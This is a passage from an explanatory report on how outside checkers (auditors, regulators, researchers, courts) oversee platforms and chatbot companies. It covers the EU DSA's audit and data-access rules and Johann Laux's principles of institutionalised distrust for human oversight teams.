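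The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury can hold a company liable for how it designed its product, even though US law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. But the jury decided only one woman's case, and its verdict doesn't estimate how many users the platforms harm. TikTok has also settled a case in Alabama, though Commission officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own findings. More chatbot cases are likely because California's SB 243, as Mills notes, lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator.

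### Who can see what, and who pays

| Who checks | What they can see | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Internal documents, systems and staff, within the scope of the audit | The company | An auditor who is too critical may lose the client |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand, including internal data | Taxpayers; in the EU, very large platforms also pay a supervisory fee | Cases take years |
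| Researchers | Public data, donated chats and, under the DSA, some internal platform data | Mostly universities and research funders | Companies can delay access or dispute it |
| Courts | Documents and testimony relevant to the dispute | The parties and the public | They act after the harm, and much evidence stays sealed |
| Readers of public reports | The figures the company publishes | The company | The company chooses what to measure |

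The DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. To protect auditors' independence, it bans fees that depend on the result, restricts other work for the same platform and limits how long one auditor can keep auditing it. But the platform still chooses its auditor. A regulator could make auditors less dependent on the platforms they audit by funding audits through an industry-wide levy and assigning the auditors itself.

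Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from these platforms to study risks in the EU. They can ask questions that a company would prefer to avoid, and other researchers can check their published work. Access to public data is a separate right, and it can be hard to use. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

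None of these DSA duties covers the example company, which is too small and offers a private chatbot. It could still hire an auditor and give researchers access to the panel of users who agreed to share their histories. The researchers should be free to publish without the company's approval, so that it can't block results it dislikes.

### Building distrust into institutions

Outside assessors can be careless or compromised too. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, so institutions should expect them to fail. Democracies already treat officials this way, with elections, courts and limited powers. People can then trust the institution without trusting everyone who works in it.

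Laux derives principles for oversight from this. Overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively and have limited powers. Their decisions should be transparent and open to challenge, with someone accountable for them. The example company could appoint its head of oversight for a fixed three-year term and require two people to agree before closing a serious case. Lena could ask someone outside the oversight team to reconsider how the team had handled her case.

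Each safeguard has a drawback. Fixed terms remove people just as they become experienced. Joint decisions are slower, so a single reviewer must still be able to act in an emergency. Publishing how reviewers decide helps users challenge their decisions but may help product teams avoid scrutiny. Reviewers who feel permanently under suspicion may choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. Having two outsiders each judge the same 2,000 old cases independently, at ten minutes per case, would take 667 hours in total, or one reviewer's full schedule for 22 weeks.

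Distrust also has no natural stopping point, because someone could always check the checkers. A company can limit this by giving the second check to people with different incentives and by spending the most on checking decisions that could do serious harm. Laux bases his principles on democratic theory and has not tested them on working oversight teams. A company or regulator could test them by introducing one principle at a time in randomly chosen teams and counting how many known cases each team misses.
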